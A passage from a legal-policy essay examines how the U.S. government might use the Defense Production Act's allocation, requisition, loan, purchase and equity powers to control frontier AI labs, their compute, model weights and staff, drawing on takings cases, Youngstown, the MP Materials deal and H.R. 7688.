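If the lab takes all 20,000 chips from training, the run has 40,000 left and needs 150 days, assuming speed is proportional to the number of chips. It finishes in late July instead of early June, which is a serious delay when competitors release new models every few months. If the lab takes them all from customers, it loses half its serving capacity. If it splits the loss proportionally, training has 48,000 chips and takes 125 days, and serving capacity falls by a fifth. Section 707 would protect the lab if customers sued over service it could not deliver because of the order.

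The set-aside only reserves the chips. The Pentagon pays when it places rated orders for them, and the rules don't guarantee payment for idle capacity. If its orders use only 5,000 chips, the lab earns nothing from the other 15,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the lab loses $720,000 a day, or about $132 million over the whole period.

The lab could seek that money under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it made growers hand over to a reserve. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that a wartime order had closed to free up workers and equipment, because the government had never taken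 possession of the mines. The idle chips are probably closer to the gold mines, because the lab keeps them and only loses their use for a time.

The lab would have a better objection if Commerce had singled it out. The rules require Commerce to distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers and not to make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that took a fifth of every large lab's compute would be much easier to defend than one that applied only to Anthropic.

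The government could also send the order to the cloud provider that rents chips to the lab. The lab would then be a displaced customer, and section 707 would protect the provider from the lab's claims. The lab might not get compensation from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, and the Supreme Court denied compensation to a buyer that lost a valuable contract as a result.

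### Licensing AI development through Title I

The Institute for Law & AI memo considers whether Title I could support a partial licensing system for frontier AI. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing requirements set by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Or it could order companies that didn't meet the requirements to prioritize other work over developing potentially dangerous models. The proposal covers hardware and the creation of models, but not their release.

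The first version would control the general distribution of chips, so it would need the section 101(b) findings. The second could be a directive, since the rules specifically allow Commerce to order a company to stop or reduce production of an item. A directive can also require a company to refrain from an action, so it might be able to delay a release, but that would go further than the memo does.

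A lab would object that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production. The memo calls the licensing idea an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and considers it unlikely. It notes that even during the pandemic, the government used the priority power to stimulate production, never to prevent or regulate it. But it also cites official guidance that the government can use both Title I powers to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, all of which people fear from advanced AI.

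The purpose objection is weaker than it sounds, because rationing has always meant stopping some production so that other production can go ahead, as when the government closed gold mines during World War II. The government would find it harder to show that slowing a dangerous model serves "national defense" as the Act defines it, when no military program needs the chips. It would have an argument, since the definition includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

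### A demand for the weights

If the government had a lab's model weights on its own servers, it could run the model without the lab's permission and retrain it without the lab's help. Researchers have repeatedly removed safety training from openly published models with a modest amount of further training. Once it had the weights, the government would therefore not need to force the company to retrain anything.

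The priority power is a poor basis for demanding model weights that a lab has never sold, for the same reasons that it is hard to use to compel a new product. The rules' exception for things a company does not supply doesn't apply to the allocation power, but the government would still have to show that weights are a "material" and that taking a copy of them counts as allocation.

The original Act makes that second step difficult. Title II, the requisition power that lapsed in 1953, let the president take equipment, supplies, materials and facilities, "or the use thereof", for national defense. He had to find that the need was immediate and that he had exhausted other ways of getting the property on fair terms, and he had to pay just compensation. If the allocation power had already let him take what he needed, Congress would have had little reason to write a separate title with stricter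 conditions.

Ordering a lab that sells only access to its model to hand over a copy of the weights looks more like requisition than like allocating the lab's output. Much of the weights' value comes from nobody else having them, so the lab would be giving up control of its main asset. The government would reasonably reply that it is not seizing anything, because the lab would keep its own weights and could go on selling access to them, and that the order resembles a compulsory software license.

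Another possible route is section 705, the information-gathering power behind Biden's reporting rule. Baker notes that it includes subpoena authority to access facilities and records. Officials might use it to inspect a model, but it is a weak basis for running that model in military operations because it covers collecting information to administer the Act.

If the statute does not authorize a handover, the president probably cannot order one on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Title II of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government had not used its seizure procedure, calling it too cumbersome for the crisis. Justice Black's majority opinion held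 that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

*Youngstown* would not by itself decide a case about weights, because Truman claimed no statutory authority for his seizure, whereas a president who demanded weights would cite section 101. But if a court held that section 101 did not cover weights, *Youngstown* would prevent the government from relying on the president's inherent constitutional power instead. A lab could also point out that when Truman lost, the Act contained a procedure for seizing property that he had ignored, and that Congress has since removed it.

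Although the DPA's seizure power ended with Title II, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses certain military orders. That law covers articles and materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, so it is a poor fit for a commercial AI service.

Compensation would be a separate dispute. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, which would help a lab whose secret weights the government had copied. But the usual remedy for a taking is money, and courts rarely stop a lawful taking if the owner can sue for payment afterward. A lab that wanted to keep its weights would therefore have to show that the order was unauthorized. That argument would normally defeat a claim for compensation, because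 courts have traditionally denied compensation for takings that officials had no power to make.

The price would also be hard to set. Courts usually award market value, but frontier labs do not normally sell their best weights outright. The government might offer the cost of the training run, while the lab would claim the profits it expected from being the only company with the model.

### The people who run the model

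Even if the government successfully demanded a lab's model weights, it would not get the staff who made them. The priority power excludes employment contracts, but the allocation clause does not.

The government could in theory claim a power to allocate people's labor, because the Act defines "services" to include any effort that supports a defense program and "person" to include an individual. A court would almost certainly reject this claim. Congress is unlikely to have let the president conscript employees in the same sentence that protects them, and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would be another obstacle.

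How much this matters depends on what the government wants. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard, argues that much of a lab's most valuable knowledge is tacit, so the government cannot seize it or transfer it to a competitor. In jhallard's imagined escalation, a model the government obtains by compulsion falls behind the frontier within a quarter, and senior researchers start to leave after the lab has to retrain it.

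That is a thought experiment, and jhallard accepts that some military uses do not need the newest model. An agency that wants to sort intercepted messages could use the weights it has for years. The staff's freedom to quit is a much stronger constraint if the government wants the lab to keep producing better models. Even then, it may weaken as labs automate their own research. jhallard expects the government to find it far easier to control a company that depends on a few executives than one that depends on hundreds of researchers.

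## Title III: loans, purchases and equity stakes

Title III lets the government offer a lab a loan, a contract or an investment, but the lab can refuse. The government gains only as much control as the company agrees to give, and companies usually agree because they need the money.

### Loan guarantees and direct loans

Under section 301, a private lender makes the loan and the government promises to cover it if the borrower defaults. Outside a declared national emergency, the U.S. Code requires the president to find first that the loan supports the supply of something essential to national defense and that the borrower can't get credit on reasonable terms without the guarantee. The president must also find that the guarantee is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need, and that repayment is reasonably assured. The borrower has to provide security worth at least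 20 percent of the loan, so a data-center builder borrowing $1 billion would need $200 million in collateral, insurance or something similar.

Section 302 lets the government lend its own money, but only to the extent that private sources won't lend on reasonable terms. This limit applies even in an emergency. The longer list of findings for direct loans applies only during a national emergency, the reverse of the rule for guarantees. The president can delegate the findings for both loans and guarantees, and Executive Order 13603 lets agency heads make them.

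Congress must normally fund Title III loans in advance and cap the total lending. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in 2024 that agencies never use the loan and guarantee powers.

If they did, a loan could give the government leverage over a lab. A guaranteed loan agreement must bar any amendment or waiver without the consent of the government's fiscal agent, the agency or Federal Reserve bank that handles the guarantee. If a lab had promised its bank to keep $2 billion in cash and was about to fall short, it would need permission from both the bank and the government to relax that promise, and officials could ask for something in return. For a direct loan, the president can set whatever terms he considers necessary. If a lab pledged its model weights as collateral and then defaulted, the government could claim them without relying on a broad reading of Title I.

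A lab would be foolish to offer its weights while it was healthy, but might have little choice if it were failing. The government cannot use loan guarantees mainly to prevent a bankruptcy unless the president certifies that the failure would directly and substantially harm defense production. He could probably justify certifying this if the military already relied on the lab's models.

### Purchases, subsidies and installed equipment

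Section 303 is the broadest part of Title III. It lets the president buy, or commit to buy, industrial resources and critical technology, and pay to develop production capabilities. Its text in the U.S. Code also lists moving emerging technologies from "commercial research and development to national defense applications", which fits adapting a commercial model for the Pentagon.

These purchases can run for ten years, include advance payments and bypass most procurement law. If the Pentagon promised to rent 20,000 chips from a new data center for ten years at $2 per chip per hour, the builder could use that promise, worth about $3.5 billion, to persuade banks to lend. In return, the Pentagon could ask for its "any lawful use" language, security rules or priority access to spare capacity. But section 303 does not override the Antideficiency Act, which generally forbids agencies to commit money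 that Congress has not provided.

The subsidy power covers only raw materials from high-cost producers and temporary increases in transport costs, so it is little use for AI. Agencies can still support a factory or a data center through the clause on production capabilities. The law firm Pillsbury lists grants among the ways agencies carry out section 303.

The government may also install its own equipment in private "plants, factories, and other industrial facilities". If a data center counts as an industrial facility, an agency could buy chips, put them in a lab's building, and negotiate for the right to decide what ran on them. This would give the agency compute without an allocation order, though the lab would have to agree to host the chips.

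Before signing a contract under section 303(a), the president must find in writing that the item is essential to national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the chosen action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical option. He cannot delegate these findings. He must also notify two congressional committees of the shortfall he wants to fix.

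Stricter rules apply once total support for one shortfall exceeds $50 million. For loans and guarantees, the president must notify the committees and wait 30 days. Actions under Section 303 also require an act of Congress.

The president can waive all of these section 303 requirements during any declared national emergency, and the text does not require the emergency to be related to the purchase. The United States has had at least one such emergency in force continuously since 1979. He can also waive them by personally determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents use the waiver with some regularity, as Biden did in 2023 and Trump did in a series of energy determinations in April 2026. The $50 million limit therefore does little to constrain a president who wants to exceed it.

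### Pipelines and coal plants as national defense

The money that followed Trump's determinations went to an unusual range of projects. It came from $1 billion that Republicans put in their July 2025 budget law, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The awards included $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. On October 22 the administration added up to $150 million for refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

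In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents now use the Act as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. He blames both parties for using an ever-expanding definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries. Biden used Title III for clean energy over the objections of some members of Congress.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright defends the coal awards, saying they strengthen energy security and supply chains. In its finding on natural gas, the administration calls adequate capacity critical to military operations and to allies. Defenders can also point to the Act's origins. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* quotes President Truman's promise of "special financial help to businessmen" so that mines and factories could produce more for defense.

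The defenders have the stronger legal argument, because Congress included energy production in the definition of national defense. Grabow's criticism is more persuasive on policy. The Energy Department promoted the refinery money partly as a way to lower prices for families, and Roll Call found Republican candidates in competitive races at several of the announcements. The New York pipeline had also stalled amid opposition from state officials, and it isn't clear that $42 million would solve that problem.

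A president who can fund a coal terminal this way could surely fund a data center or its power supply. In March 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* proposed using Title III for public-private lending to build new power generation, and Title I to speed up production of data-center components. The think tank argued that American electricity generation had barely grown since 2008, while China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. The 2026 awards funded power plants and transmission lines directly, instead of through the lending the think tank had proposed.

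### The Pentagon as a shareholder

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. The company's securities filings cite section 303 as the authority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of the money came from the 2025 budget law, so it did not come only from the existing DPA Fund, according to Mason, Sainz and colleagues in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*.

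The Pentagon can convert its preferred stock into common shares, and it also received a warrant to buy more shares at a fixed price. Together, the preferred stock and warrant covered shares equal to 15 percent of the common stock outstanding before the deal, or about 13 percent of the total after adding those shares. The Pentagon also guaranteed MP a price of $110 per kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. If the market price were $55, the Pentagon would owe MP the other $55 per kilogram. If the price rose above $110, the Pentagon would get 30 percent of the excess, or $12 per kilogram at a price of $150.

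In exchange, MP agreed to get the Pentagon's consent before nominating foreign citizens to its board or making certain equity and asset deals. It also agreed to end its share buybacks and stop selling to certain foreign trading partners. These terms are mostly vetoes and do not let the Pentagon run the mine. Similar terms at a lab could block a merger, a sale of model weights or sales to a foreign customer, but would not let the Pentagon order the lab to retrain a model.

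Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, say the deal positions MP to meet domestic defense needs for the foreseeable future and to compete globally. It is doubtful that section 303 allows the deal to include shares. MP warned investors about the "unconventional use" of Title III, and Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, concludes that the Pentagon probably lacks the authority. The Act never mentions equity, and Congress did not grant the White House budget office's request for explicit permission to buy stakes.

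The government's best reply is that section 303 lets the president "make provision" for developing production capabilities, and buying new shares gives a company money to build them. Press answers that the phrase originally referred to contracts, and that a power to acquire interests in companies would have made much of the old Title II redundant. This second argument is weak because requisition under Title II was compulsory, while MP sold its shares voluntarily. The failed request to Congress is better evidence against the Pentagon's position.

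A court may never decide the question, because a company that wanted the investment has no reason to sue and most outsiders lack standing. But Press suggests that when the Pentagon buys from a company it partly owns, a competitor could challenge the contract award as a conflict of interest. In January 2026, for example, the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business. A rival AI lab could try the same argument if the Pentagon bought shares in one frontier lab and then gave it a large contract.

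### How much would it cost to buy into a lab?

The DPA Fund, which pays for Title III, may carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), which works out to $750 million about every 30 hours.

But the cap does not limit what Congress can appropriate. Congress provided $10 billion for DPA work during the pandemic, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon earmarked much of that request for chemicals, strategic materials and munitions, and the full amount equals only about seven weeks of Amazon's planned spending.

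If investors valued a lab at $500 billion, a 15 percent stake would cost $75 billion, more than twice the Pentagon's whole request. The $400 million that made the Pentagon an important shareholder in MP would buy less than a tenth of one percent. The government could still negotiate for vetoes alongside a small stake, but a lab with eager private investors would have little reason to grant them. The lab might reconsider if it were short of cash, or if the government were also threatening it with export controls.

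A data-center builder is a more realistic candidate. Like MP, it has to spend heavily before it earns anything, and a guaranteed customer can determine whether it gets a loan. The government's influence over the builder could also affect a lab that rents chips from it.

LawAI suggested in a 2024 memo that the government could also attach conditions to Title III contracts that help it track or license AI hardware and models. The Pentagon typically awards Title III funds through technology investment agreements, which LawAI notes usually involve significant government oversight. But LawAI acknowledges that the size of the Fund limits the government's influence.

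Such conditions would bind only companies that took the money, and the labs most opposed to oversight could decline it. The conditions would probably work better for hardware companies. Biden approved Title III spending on advanced chip packaging in 2023, and a packaging company that wanted such money might agree to report its largest customers.

The First Amendment also limits the conditions the government can attach to funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A lab could cite that case to challenge a condition on how it trained the models it sold to customers other than the government.

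The government would also need people who could negotiate these deals. Schadlow finds that the Pentagon's DPA offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to evaluate many projects.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688, the House bill that would also limit when the president can use Title I, would raise the Fund's carryover cap to $2 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would have a member of an interagency committee make the section 303 findings instead of the president, and that member could not delegate the task. The treasury secretary would replace the defense secretary as manager of the Fund.

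The bill would raise the $50 million notice threshold to $100 million and drop the requirement for an act of Congress, but it would also abolish the waivers. Presidents have regularly waived the current rules, so looser rules that they could not waive might restrain them more.

The bill would forbid any equity purchase that left the government with 15 percent or more of a company, and officials would have to sell any stake as soon as commercially feasible. Before a purchase, the fund manager would have to report that the company could not raise more equity privately on commercially reasonable terms. That requirement would rule out most frontier labs for as long as investors kept funding them, but a lab in financial trouble could still qualify.

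The Senate has taken a different approach in its fiscal 2027 defense policy bill. According to press reports, the bill would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital the authority to buy equity and limit the size of the investments and the fields they could cover. The office already lends to companies in 33 categories of technology. The list of categories in Mason and colleagues includes chip manufacturing and edge computing but does not name AI models.
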